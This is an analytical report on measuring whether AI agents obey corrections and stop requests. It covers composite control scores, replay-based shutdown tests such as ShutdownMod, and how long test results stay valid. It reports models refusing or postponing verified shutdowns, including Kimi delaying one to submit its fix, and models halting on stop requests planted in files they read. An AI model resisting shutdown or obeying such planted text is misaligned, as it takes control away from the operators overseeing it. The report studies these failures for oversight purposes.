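The five levels also assume that a lower score always calls for tighter restrictions. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, examined a similar assumption for scores that predict whether an agent will fail its task. They stopped agents built on small models partway through household chores in ALFWorld, a text-based environment, and tried three options from that point: letting the agent carry on, handing over to an expert, and quitting. When the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%, and the score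 couldn't distinguish between the two groups.

Better calibration cut the calibration error of a confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006 but left the quality of the decisions unchanged, because it changed the scores without changing how they ranked the situations. Training the same predictor on how much the handover would achieve reduced the average loss from wrong choices from 0.51 to 0.09.

These scores concerned task failure, but control scores could easily have the same problem. A drone that ignores corrections because its radio link is down and a drone that ignores them because it believes false data might both score 0.4. Resetting the first drone's beliefs would not help. An operator who sees only the 0.4 can't tell which problem a drone has, so they also need the score's components.

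### The example mission, recalculated

In Sahoo's invented mission, eight drones watch a river crossing. At minute 23 an adversary feeds them false sensor data, and three of them come to believe in a target that isn't there. At minute 28 the commander tells them to disregard it, but one drone moves only 40% of its sensor time away from the false target. At minute 33 the commander resets that drone's beliefs, and by minute 45 everything is back to normal.

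| Minute | Lowest component, as reported | Reported score | Score with a fixed target of 1.0 and no new budget | Average of the six reported components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Correction, 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 23 | Belief, 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| 28 | Belief, 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| 33 | Irreversibility, 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 45 | Not given | 0.86 | At most 0.71 | Not given |

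The reported scores don't follow from a single set of rules. At minute 0 the correction ratio and the correction component are both 0.92, which is possible only if the target is 1.0. At minute 28 a ratio of 0.4 becomes a component of 0.67, which requires a target of 0.6. By minute 33 the target is 1.0 again. Sahoo may have intended the target to depend on the size of the correction, since his certification rules require a ratio of 0.9 for large corrections and 0.6 for moderate ones. But neither target would produce the component of 0.92 at minute 0.

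The choice of target affects the score considerably. With a target of 1.0 throughout, the correction component and the overall score are both 0.40 at minute 28. That is the lowest score at the restricted level, and below it the drones would need authorisation for every action. With a target of 0.6 throughout, the score at minute 28 stays at 0.58 because the belief component is the lowest. The score at the start rises from 0.92 to 0.95.

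The recovery is harder to explain. The overall score can reach 0.86 at minute 45 only if every component is at least 0.86, but irreversibility was 0.71 twelve minutes earlier. The amount of irreversibility used is a running total that can't go down, so the only way to raise the component is to renew or enlarge the budget. Sahoo's appendix allows a commander to do this, but the mission description doesn't mention it. Without a renewed or larger budget, the overall score can't rise above 0.71, and the drones stay at the elevated level until the end.

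Each drone has a budget of 5, so a component of 0.71 means it has used 1.45. To raise the component to 0.86 without erasing past use, the commander would have to raise the budget to about 10.4. That would improve the score without making any drone easier to control. An operator who keeps a history of these scores should store the budget, targets and maximum times with them, or a change in the settings will look like a change in the agent.

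Two smaller details also look wrong. A drone counts towards the swarm component only if it responds correctly to the latest probe and behaves in line with its last confirmed orders. At minute 28 one drone had acknowledged an order but was mostly not following it, so the component should arguably be 7/8, not the reported 1.0. The correction ratio of 0.4 is for that drone alone. Two others complied fully, so an average over the three would be 0.8, but the formulas include no rule for combining the drones' ratios into one for the group.

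The minimum at minute 28 was 0.58, and it came from the belief component alone. It would have been the same if every drone had followed the operator's correction perfectly. Sahoo is therefore wrong to write that the minimum captured the combined effect of two failures, when the agent resisted both the operator's beliefs and the operator's correction.

These flaws suggest that nobody has yet run the formulas on data, where a score that recovers for no reason would have been hard to miss. They are all easy to fix, and they don't show that the idea is bad.

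### What noise does to the minimum

The mission treats every component as exact, but most would be estimates. An evaluator judging how well an agent understood its instructions will sometimes be a little too generous and sometimes too harsh. When a score is the minimum of several estimates, these errors don't cancel out, because the minimum tends to pick the component that was underestimated most.

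Suppose all six components are truly 0.85, so the agent belongs at the normal level, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest of six such errors is on average 1.27 standard deviations below zero, so the expected score is

0.85 − 1.27 × 0.05 ≈ 0.79

This is below the 0.8 line between normal and elevated monitoring. Each component has about a 16% chance of being measured below 0.8, and the chance that at least one of them is below it is

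1 − 0.841^6 ≈ 0.65

So about two in three readings would lead to extra monitoring of an agent that doesn't need it. More components make this worse. With twelve components instead of six and the same true values, the expected score is about 0.77.

The assumptions are deliberately simple, and the real effect may be smaller. A clock measures the time since the last checkpoint almost exactly, and the irreversibility used is a sum. If only the other four components are noisy, the expected score is still slightly under 0.80, and half the readings are below the line. Correlated errors would also reduce the effect. If all six components always shared the same error, the average score would be 0.85 and only 16% of readings would be below the line.

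An operator can correct for this by lowering the line. Under the original assumptions, a line at about 0.73 would keep false alarms down to 5% of readings, but detection would be slower because most readings would miss a component that had really fallen to 0.75. The operator could also wait for two low readings in a row. With independent errors, two in a row would still occur by chance about 42% of the time at the 0.8 line, and a disobedient agent would keep working during the wait. Sahoo mentions the behaviour of the score over time as an open problem and doesn't propose a rule for it.

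### Minimum, average or separate numbers

This kind of noise hardly affects an average, because high errors and low errors mostly cancel. But a good result on one component can make up for a terrible result on another. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that this can happen with any weighted average that has at least two components. Suppose that, on Sahoo's six components, agent A scores 0 on correction and 1 on everything else, while agent B scores 0.8 on everything. With equal weights, A's average is 0.83 and B's is 0.80. A looks better, and would even be at the normal level, although it ignores every correction. The paper recommends checking first that a system meets each safety requirement and using the average only to rank the systems that do.

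The invented mission shows the same effect in a milder form. If the level had been based on the average, the drones would have stayed at the normal level at minute 23, when three of them had accepted false data, and would never have reached the restricted level.

Designers of economic and social indices have long dealt with this problem. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) points out that people usually choose the weights in an average to express importance, but the weights actually set how much of one dimension can make up for a lack of another. Equal weights are also a choice, and may hide the lack of any reason for the weighting. Where a gain in one dimension shouldn't compensate for a loss in another, the handbook advises against both the ordinary and the geometric average. The geometric average multiplies the components and takes a root, so a single zero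 makes the whole score zero, but moderate problems lower it only a little. At minute 28 it is 0.77, while the ordinary average is 0.78.

For control, a recent checkpoint can't make up for an ignored stop request, but some other trade-offs are more reasonable. If ProcCtrlBench's interpretability score combines several features of the log, a clear plan at the start might well make up for sparse comments later. A sensible design could average within components but not across them.

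Other rules besides the minimum also avoid this kind of compensation. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) compared five rules for combining three grades that describe how independent an audit of an AI system is. It found that averaging overstated the quality of the audit, while the minimum and several other rules rarely did. Multiplying the grades was even more cautious than taking the minimum. The remaining argument for the minimum is that people can understand it, since it identifies the weakest component and a product doesn't. A product of six components would also need a different scale, because six values of 0.85 multiply to 0.38.

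Other designs limit which components go into the minimum. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026), which measures how well a record lets someone reconstruct an agent's decision, first reports all eight of its components. Its headline number is the minimum of only the components the claim in question depends on. A company that wants to know whether its coding agent accepts corrections could leave out synchronisation, so that a late checkpoint wouldn't lower the headline number.

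*Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes AgentPex, a system for scoring recorded runs. AgentPex takes a weighted average of a run's component scores and caps it at the lowest critical component score. An agent that violates an essential rule therefore can't make up for it with good results elsewhere, and noise in the minor components has less influence.

The table compares four of these options for Sahoo's six components, with the same noise as before. The last column ignores the noise.

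| Rule | Chance of an alarm when all six are truly 0.85 | Result when correction falls to 0 and the others stay at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum, alarm below 0.8 | 65% | 0 |
| Average, alarm below 0.8 | 0.7% | 0.71 |
| Average capped by two critical components, alarm below 0.8 | About 30% | 0, if correction is critical |
| Six separate numbers with Sahoo's alert lines | 0.3% | An alert for correction |

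Separate numbers do well in this comparison partly because their alert thresholds are lower. If the correction component falls from 0.85 to 0.65, the minimum moves the agent to the elevated level, but the separate correction number triggers no alert because its threshold is 0.6. An operator could raise the thresholds and accept more false alarms. Separate numbers are harder to use in practice because someone has to watch six of them for each agent, and a program that restricts an agent automatically still needs a rule for when to do so.

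Such a program could take the minimum of only the few components that matter for the restriction and set a threshold that allows for measurement error. The operator's display and the stored record should include all six components, because people can use them to calculate a minimum or an average later but can't recover them from a single score such as 0.58.

Publishing one figure for a whole month hides problems in the same way, because it averages across runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an average would hide rare disasters, such as those caused by an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%. But the paper's separate safety score is one minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. That agent would score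 1 − 0.01 × 1, or 0.99, which looks excellent.

ProcCtrlBench's best configuration scored 0.75, which could likewise come from 200 runs that all scored about 0.75, or from 150 perfect runs and 50 in which nobody could have regained control. A company that uses per-run scores should therefore also report how many runs fell below a fixed threshold, along with the total number of runs. If none did, the bounds for clean test results apply here too, so 200 independent runs without a low score would still be compatible with a true low-score rate of about 1.5%.

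## Testing for obedience on runs where nobody intervenes

If nobody corrects the agent during a run, Sahoo's correction ratio is undefined. The operator wanted no change and the agent made none, so the formula divides zero by zero. Software that tracks the score still has to handle these runs somehow. Suppose a company's coding agent makes 100 runs, engineers correct it on five of them, and it ignores two of the corrections. If the software counts the other 95 runs as perfectly obedient, average compliance is 98%, even though the agent ignored 40% of the corrections it received. If the software repeats the last measured value, an agent that obeyed on Monday still looks obedient on Friday, even if nobody has corrected it since. The software can leave the uncorrected runs blank, but then 95% of all runs have no correction score.

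An operator can collect the missing evidence of obedience by waiting for users to correct the agent, inserting probes into live runs, or adding a stop request to a copy of a recorded run.

### Waiting for users to correct the agent

Users often correct coding agents, at least when they are present. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, close to the 5% that Anthropic found for new users. In another 45.7% of turns, they pushed back after the agent had finished, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. These developers were early adopters, and a language model classified the pushback, so the figures are approximate.

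Little of this shows whether the agent would stop. Pushback comes after the turn is over, when the agent has no work left to stop. It can show whether the agent follows a correction, so it could supply the correction ratio for many runs. Interruptions come in the middle of the work, but some end the session, leaving no further behaviour to score. When Baumann and colleagues read the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings, interruptions that ended the session early were among the most common problems.

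Natural corrections are also a biased sample. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of surveyed developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, mainly when it departed from the intent, scope or direction of the task. Agents that receive corrections have therefore often misread their instructions already, and they may misread the correction too, so their non-compliance rate could be higher than on ordinary runs. That rate may still be more useful for emergencies, because people usually try to stop an agent when something has gone wrong.

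Unsupervised runs contribute almost nothing to this sample. On Anthropic's public API, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Natural corrections may therefore be scarcer on complex tasks, where an operator has more to worry about.

When nobody intervenes, software can supply some of the missing corrections. *Wink* (2026) describes a second agent that runs alongside a coding agent, detects when the coding agent has departed from its instructions, and inserts a correction. In the paper's example, the coding agent acknowledges the correction and makes the right tool call. With almost no extra work, an operator could record whether the coding agent obeys each correction, even on runs that nobody watches. But this measures obedience only after the software has detected a mistake.

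### Probing live runs

Sahoo's control probes are small, inconsequential corrections that the agent can't distinguish from routine commands. In his invented mission, the commander probes the three drones that have accepted false data, and the repaired drone has a correction ratio of 0.88 on a later probe.

It is hard to make a probe both harmless and informative. If an engineer tells the coding agent to rename a variable, the agent can comply and still finish its task, but the same agent might refuse to abandon a nearly complete database migration. Sahoo expects probes to reveal resistance before it matters. That requires agents to start resisting small corrections before large ones, and he gives no evidence that they do.

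A stop request is a more direct test, but it interferes with the work, and if the agent obeys, someone has to restart it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested how well web agents built on six models cope when a user adds to, revises or withdraws part of a request midway. The agents often continued with outdated assumptions or gave answers that didn't fit the new goal. A stop request followed by "never mind, carry on" puts an agent through two such changes without any benefit to the user. It also alters the rest of the run, which no longer shows what the agent would have done without the request.

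Testing an agent with a live stop request is too risky at a critical moment, so a careful operator would test at a quieter point, when the agent also has less reason to refuse. If the agent remembers earlier runs, it could also learn that operators who say "stop" usually tell it to continue a minute later.

Live probes also accumulate slowly. If the company makes 1,000 runs a month and is willing to interrupt 2% of them, it gets 20 probes a month. It would need about 15 months to collect the 299 clean results that bound the refusal rate at 1%, and the agent would almost certainly have changed by then.

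### Putting the stop request into a copy

*ShutdownMod*, published in October 2026, avoids most of this interference because it tests a copy of the run. The method has five steps:

1. Record a run, or take an existing recording.
2. Choose a point in the recording and delete everything after it.
3. Add a stop request at that point.
4. Ask the model for its next reply. It can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or ask to check the request's signature. If it asks for the check, the test software returns the result and the model gets another turn.
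5. Classify the outcome. Postponing, refusing and continuing with the task all count as non-compliance.

The signature shows that a request came from the trusted operator. Before the request arrives, the agent's instructions already contain a short fingerprint of the operator's key. The test software signs each request with that key, outside the agent's reach, and the agent can run a check to confirm that the signature matches. The check is optional, so an agent that stops without running it has still complied.

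The trial covered seven models, fifty tasks or sessions from each of three datasets, six wordings of the request and ten positions, which makes 63,000 planned tests. The datasets were SWE-bench Verified (bug fixes), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and a sample of real sessions from SWE-chat.

| Dataset | Non-compliance | No clear decision | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.8% | 2.4% | 96.8% |
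| Terminal-Bench 2 | 3.6% | 6.0% | 90.3% |
| SWE-chat | 1.4% | 1.9% | 96.7% |

The headline rates look better than they are because they don't count the middle column as failures. That column contains replies in which the model neither stopped nor visibly continued, such as empty or badly formatted ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 has a non-compliance rate of zero on Terminal-Bench, but it registered a stop in only 93.9% of tests. In some of the remaining tests, the model may have given up the task without saying so in the required form. An operator who needs a confirmed stop would still have to count every middle-column reply as a failure, which would raise the headline failure rate on Terminal-Bench from 3.6% to 9.7%.

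The differences between datasets are also hard to interpret. On SWE-bench the request replaced the result of the agent's last command, on Terminal-Bench it appeared below that result, and on SWE-chat it came as a message from the user. The scoring rules differed as well. So the higher rate on Terminal-Bench doesn't prove that agents are harder to stop during command-line work.

The rate for one model and one wording can be much higher than any of these averages. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 27.5% of Terminal-Bench requests that cited a production incident and 2.3% of those that said the task had been cancelled.

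### What changes without a signature

The same seven models also received stop requests as unsigned plain text, with no way to check the source. On Terminal-Bench, *ShutdownMod* reports that Qwen's non-compliance rose from 11.7% to 47.5% and Fable 5's from zero to 23.0%.

The scoring partly explains these increases. In the runs without a signature, replies with no clear decision counted as non-compliant, while in the main runs they did not. A fairer comparison counts every reply that didn't register a stop as a failure in both conditions. The table does this for Terminal-Bench. It also includes a third experiment, in which the stop request was hidden in a file or query result that the agent read during its task, and the agent should have kept working.

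| Model | Did not stop, signed request | Did not stop, unsigned request | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

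Six of the seven models still stop less often when they can't check the source, so the effect is at least partly real. But the average failure rate rises only from 9.7% to 17.3% on Terminal-Bench, a much smaller increase than the published 3.6% suggests, and from 3.2% to 6.6% on SWE-bench. On Terminal-Bench, DeepSeek instead stops far more often without a signature. A fifth of its replies in the main runs contained no clear decision, so the signature protocol may have confused it.

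The last column shows why an operator shouldn't simply prefer the agent that stops most readily. Gemini rarely ignored a genuine request, but it stopped for 26 of the 32 planted ones, so anyone who can get text into a file it reads could probably halt it. Qwen stopped for none of the planted requests but ignored almost half of the genuine unsigned ones. The planted requests came without the signature check, so they don't show whether the check would have protected Gemini. The samples are small, and Qwen's result is compatible with a true rate of stopping for planted requests of about 9%.

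Wording had a large effect here too. Two unsigned requests both told the agent to terminate immediately, but one cited a human overseer and the other began with a warning about the token budget, the limit on how much text the model may process. Pooled over the models, the failure rate on Terminal-Bench was 3.1% for the first and 31.1% for the second. In one test with the budget warning, Kimi treated the order to stop as a reason to hurry, responding, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

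### Refusals after a successful check

Some agents confirmed that a request was genuine and still didn't stop. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of non-compliant replies came after a successful signature check, compared with 25.1% on SWE-bench and 11.4% on Terminal-Bench.

Despite the 60.8% figure, agents disobeyed less often after successfully checking the signature. Agents checked it successfully in 73.6% of all SWE-chat tests, and by those figures the non-compliance rate was about 1.1% after a successful check and 2.0% otherwise. For Qwen, the rates were 5.4% and 12.3%. These differences don't prove that the check makes agents more obedient, because the agents chose when to use it.

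Not all of these replies were outright refusals. Four in five of the non-compliant SWE-chat replies that followed a successful check used the command for postponing the shutdown. A model labelled the reasons for non-compliance in SWE-chat, including in replies where the agent had not checked the shutdown. In 18.5% of the non-compliant replies it could label, the agent accepted the shutdown and asked for no extra time, but still chose "postpone". These agents may have misunderstood the command, and clearer instructions might fix this. Kimi, however, once confirmed that a shutdown was genuine and postponed it because its fix was complete but not yet submitted, which is much closer to the behaviour an operator should worry about. A per-run score that counts both cases as refusals hides this difference, so the operator should keep the replies.

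Explicit answers don't reveal every failure. On the two benchmarks, most non-compliant agents issued the next command without saying that they were refusing or postponing anything.

### Where in the run the request arrives

How agents responded also depended on when in the run the request came. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the run to 1.2% in the last, and more agents said near the end that they were almost finished. On Terminal-Bench, non-compliance peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end. On SWE-chat, it stayed between 1.2% and 1.5%.

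The models differed even more than these averages suggest. From the first tenth of the Terminal-Bench runs to the last, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, while DeepSeek's rose from 1.0% to 8.7%. A test that always sent its request early would rank DeepSeek far ahead, and one that always sent it late would rank Qwen ahead. Most of Qwen's improvement came from a drop in replies that called the request suspicious, so Qwen may not have become more willing to give up its work.

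Position here means the share of recorded messages or command results that come before the request. An agent can be 90% of the way through its messages and still have half the work to do.

### What a replay leaves out

The test software blocked every task command the agent proposed after the request. When the agent chose to stop, its reply therefore shows what the model would have said, but not that a running process would have ended and stayed ended. An agent that postponed the shutdown couldn't finish its step and stop a minute later. The agent also couldn't persuade an operator not to send the request.

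On the two benchmarks, each model continued its own recorded runs. On SWE-chat, all seven models continued the same fifty sessions, which another model might have produced. A model could therefore start thirty steps into a plan it would never have made, and it is unclear whether that would make it more or less likely to stop. An operator who scores their own agent's runs avoids this problem, as long as the model hasn't changed since the recording.

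Related work at OpenAI suggests that a borrowed history may be a smaller problem than a replay environment that differs from the real one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and had a new one write the next response. They used the results to forecast how often the new model would misbehave in 20 specific ways, and checked the forecasts after its release. The worst forecast was 21 times too low. Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay and the real environment, such as tools that didn't work the same way. If the two environments had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

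That evidence applies only partly here. The older model was closely related to the new one, while a SWE-chat session may come from a different company's model. The study also didn't measure obedience to stop requests. But a stop test needs only a reply or two and no working tools, so it may be less affected by an unrealistic environment than the study's forecasts were.

The choice of sessions is a more serious limitation for long runs. *ShutdownMod* used SWE-chat sessions with a single task prompt and 8 to 60 tool calls, and excluded any in which the software had condensed the conversation. Summer Yue's agent lost her instruction through that kind of condensing, so an operator who copied these selection rules would leave out the runs most like hers.

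### Whether the tests looked like tests

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so *ShutdownMod* used two other models to rate each transcript from 0 to 1 on how much it looked like an evaluation.

| Dataset | Before the stop request | With the stop request and reply |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.920 | 0.948 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 0.973 | 0.975 |
| SWE-chat | 0.430 | 0.788 |

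The benchmark runs already looked like evaluations, so the stop request could hardly make them easier to recognise as such. The real sessions looked much more natural until the request arrived. Requests near the end of a session stood out less than early ones (0.74 versus 0.85), possibly because the judges had seen more ordinary work by then.

The same judges gave an average of 0.807 to a separate set of transcripts from real use, so by their standards the SWE-chat tests, at 0.788, looked about as natural as real conversations. The 0.788 is not a 79% probability that the transcript is a test. The judges were also not the agents taking the test, so these scores don't show whether an agent would notice something the judges missed.

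### A score for a single run

*ShutdownMod* reports rates for models, but an operator could use its method to score individual runs. In a hypothetical example, after the coding agent finishes a run, the company makes ten copies of the run, cuts each at a different point, and adds a stop request. The run's score is the fraction of copies in which the agent stops.

Ten copies of a run use few resources compared with ten live probes. Each copy needs one model reply, or two if the agent checks the signature. For each reply, the model has to read the history up to the cut, which averages half the run if the cuts are evenly spaced. The agent already rereads its history at every step, so for a run of sixty steps, ten copies would add about a sixth to the text the model reads, or a third if the agent always checks the signature.

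The score is very imprecise, however. If the agent stops in all ten copies, the zero-failure bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

so a perfect score is still compatible with an agent that would refuse about one request in four at a random point in that run. With one refusal in ten, the bound rises to 39%. Comparisons between runs are no better. If one run has no refusals and another has four, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 9% of the time even if the agent were equally obedient in both.

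Most runs would get a perfect score. At the Terminal-Bench non-compliance rate of 3.6%, 69% of runs would have no refusals in ten copies if the copies were independent. An operator who looked at these scores one by one would mostly see tens, with an occasional nine that might not be meaningful.

The company should therefore pool the results of many runs. Thirty runs with ten copies each give 300 tests, and if the agent stops in all of them, the bound is 1.0%. But copies of the same run share a task and a history, so their results are likely to be correlated. If the correlation is 0.1, the 300 tests give only as much information as about 158 independent ones, and the bound is 1.9%. Testing one copy of each of 300 runs would avoid this loss.

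Ten copies of one run are more useful for finding where the agent becomes hard to stop. If it obeys in the first six copies and refuses in the last four, an engineer can read what happened between the sixth and the seventh. If a run matters a great deal, the company can make 300 copies of it.

### Choosing which runs to test

A random sample gives the simplest estimate for all runs, but it includes few of the unusual ones. Suppose the company makes 900 short runs and 100 long ones in a month and can do 200 tests, one per run. A random sample would contain about 20 long runs. If the agent stopped in every one, its refusal rate in long runs could still be as high as 14%. Testing 100 short runs and all 100 long ones instead would lower that bound to 3.0% if the agent again stopped in every long run.

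The company then has to weight the two groups by their real shares of its runs. If the agent refuses once in the 100 short runs and 40 times in the 100 long ones, the plain average is 20.5%, but the weighted rate is 4.9% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40%).

Some evidence suggests that factors besides length can help identify which runs deserve extra tests. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, found that agents working at the command line violated users' constraints more often than agents inside a code editor, and that the damage more often reached the wider project or systems outside it. Problems also tended to persist across neighbouring sessions in the same repository, so after one bad session a company could test the next few there more heavily. The developers surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* often wanted the agent to check in when it departed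 from the plan or exceeded the expected time or cost. Software can automatically detect at least the time and cost overruns.

The points at which to cut a run also need to be chosen carefully. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions on its public interface are irreversible. At that rate, ten random cuts have about an 8% chance of including one directly before an irreversible action. An operator who wants to test those moments has to place cuts there deliberately. A replay makes this possible without risking real data.

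Live probes are still useful for checking the replays. A company could send real stop requests on a few low-stakes runs, then replay each run from the same point and compare the responses. If an agent stops in the replay but keeps working in the live run, the replayed scores are too optimistic. Even 20 live probes a month would reveal a large discrepancy. *ShutdownMod* doesn't include this comparison because it interrupted no live processes.

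## How long a result stays valid

Each result describes the agent as it was at the time, whether the company tests its coding agent once in March or replays recorded runs every week. A result can no longer be relied on when something it depends on changes, or when nobody has checked for so long that they can't tell whether anything has changed. The table gives a hypothetical change for each thing the March result depends on.

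| The March result depends on | A later change | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The provider releases an update | The new model responds to stop requests differently |
| Instructions | An engineer adds "always finish a migration you have started" | The agent finishes the migration before it stops |
| Tools | A new tool starts jobs on a remote server | The agent stops but its jobs keep running |
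| Permissions | The agent can now edit the script that halts it | It can interfere with a shutdown, which was impossible in March |
| Memory | The agent has stored a note that "stop" is usually followed by "carry on" | It pauses briefly and continues |
| Users | Support staff start using the agent and type "hold on a moment" | It treats a stop request as small talk |
| Other agents | The agent hands part of its work to a second agent | The stop request never reaches the second agent |

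Grok 4's resistance to shutdown fell from 67% to 2% when Palisade strengthened one instruction, so a good result might no longer hold after a similarly small edit that weakens the instructions.

An agent's memory can also retain an old rule after someone has replaced it. *Experience Rot* (2026) describes an experiment by Nakayashiki in which agents inherited memories containing an outdated constraint. When the agents could use only two of their six actions for checking, they rarely consulted the source record. When they could use four, they consulted it in 88.7% of cases.

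Some changes happen outside the agent. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent that its operator evaluated under certain assumptions about market volatility. A severe market disruption can break those assumptions without any change to the agent's model, tools or credentials. Other companies' agents are especially hard to keep track of. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach.

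### How quickly the tested configuration disappears

Suppose the model, instructions, tools and permissions each have a 10% chance of changing in any week, independently of each other. The probability that all four are still the same after four weeks is

0.9^(4 × 4) = 0.9^16 ≈ 0.19

so there is only about a 19% chance that the company is still running the configuration it tested. The 10% is an assumption, and a real company could estimate it from its own change log.

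How long a result stays valid depends heavily on whether changes come separately. If the company bundles all its changes into releases, and each week has a 10% chance of a release, the configuration has a 66% chance (0.9^4) of staying the same for four weeks. Many changes also have nothing to do with stopping. If only one in five matters, the result has a 72% chance (0.98^16) of staying valid through four weeks of separate changes, though the company usually won't know in advance which changes matter.

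These probabilities fall smoothly over time, but an actual result stays valid until something relevant changes, and may then lose all its validity at once. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) models the ageing of evidence as exponential decay, but only as a heuristic, because real decay often comes in jumps and sometimes reverses. If the company goes back to the exact March configuration, for example, the March result becomes relevant again. Age in days is therefore a poor measure of validity by itself, and *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) warns against using it to set a single penalty for all evidence.

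### A jump between two releases

*The Pushback Paradox* (Bühler, Exler and colleagues, October 2026) found a very large jump between two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. Its test is based on a psychology experiment that offered children one marshmallow immediately or two if they waited. A model answers "take" or "wait" in each of up to 15 rounds, and a user always orders it to choose the option with the smaller reward.

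In the passive probe, a model that takes gets one marshmallow in that round and every remaining round, so taking immediately is worth 15 marshmallows. Waiting until the end is worth only three, but the user orders the model to wait. Bühler and colleagues use obedience here to measure whether a user can stop the model. In the active probe, taking pays one marshmallow and waiting until the end pays two, but the user orders the model to take. Obedience in this probe measures how easily a user can talk the model into a loss.

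Each probe ran 20 times on each of twelve models, seven of which mostly obeyed in both probes. Claude Opus 4.6 obeyed the order to wait in one of 20 trials, while Opus 4.7 obeyed it in all 20. Neither version obeyed the order to take. Twenty trials is a small sample, but the difference on the order to wait is very unlikely to be luck, because the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ends at 25% and the interval for Opus 4.7 starts at 83%.

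A company that had tested Opus 4.6 on this task and assumed the result still held for 4.7 would have greatly underestimated the newer model's obedience. Another release could lower obedience instead. The company couldn't have relied on results from a related model either, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 waited in all 20 trials while Opus 4.6 almost never did.

But this is a toy task in which the model acts by writing a word in a formatted reply, with no tools connected and no half-finished work to abandon. The order comes from a user, so the results don't show how the models respond to instructions from a developer. Opus 4.6 disobeyed the order to wait in 19 trials. In 11 of them it called the order a test or a manipulation, and it might respond differently to an order it treated as real.

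The scoring can also count confusion as disobedience. In 13 of its passive trials, Qwen3-30B-A3B waited for 14 rounds and then took in the last round, apparently because it treated the session as over.

The study is good evidence that a single release can overturn a result of this kind, but it provides little evidence of how either version of Opus would respond to a stop request during a database migration. Bühler and colleagues suggest repeating the measurement at each major release, but a company that judged by version numbers alone might have classed the move from 4.6 to 4.7 as minor and skipped the measurement.

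### Expiry dates and triggers for retesting

The 2026 Singapore Consensus includes a principle called runtime assurance, which requires an agent's accumulated state and actions to keep satisfying the properties that developers validated, even as its inputs and environment change. The accompanying guidance recommends saving checkpoints of the agent's memory so that operators can roll it back, and monitoring for drift without relying on the agent's own reports. The guidance draws on company practices and regulation. It reports no trial of the principle as a whole and doesn't specify when a test result expires.

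Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a more specific procedure. Each piece of evidence gets an entry in a register that lists the claim it supports, the exact configuration tested, the date, an owner, a review date and, optionally, a hard expiry date. The entry also states how strongly the evidence depends on each component. When a component changes, a table determines what happens:

| Dependence on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
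|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means the company can't use the evidence for new decisions until it repeats the test, although an existing permission can continue until a deadline. If the evidence becomes invalid, the claim counts as unresolved and someone has to reconsider any permission based on it.

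This spares a company from repeating every test after every change. But the size of a change doesn't reliably predict its effect on stopping. The sentence that made the difference for Grok 4 would probably count as a patch to the instructions, and in Srivastava's worked example, such a patch affects none of the four pieces of evidence. For a stop test, it would be safer to treat any edit to the standing instructions as at least a minor change to a critical component.

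The table also works only for declared dependencies. If the March entry lists the model and tools but omits memory, a change in memory doesn't affect the entry. Srivastava acknowledges that the rules don't handle a long series of small patches either, and recommends that companies limit the total size of those patches.

Event triggers can't catch changes that nobody notices. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes an aerospace company whose legal staff had built an agent for sensitive work. When someone asked how they would find out if it stopped working correctly, and who would be alerted, nobody knew.

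Retesting on a fixed schedule helps with changes that go unnoticed. If such a change is equally likely on any day, a monthly retest leaves the company relying on an outdated result for about two weeks on average. For the most serious risks, Srivastava suggests retesting controls monthly and renewing the permission to operate at least every 90 days. If each of four components has a 10% weekly chance of changing, as assumed earlier, the tested configuration has less than a 1% chance of staying unchanged for 13 weeks (0.9^52), so the 90-day limit is useful only as a backstop for the other checks.

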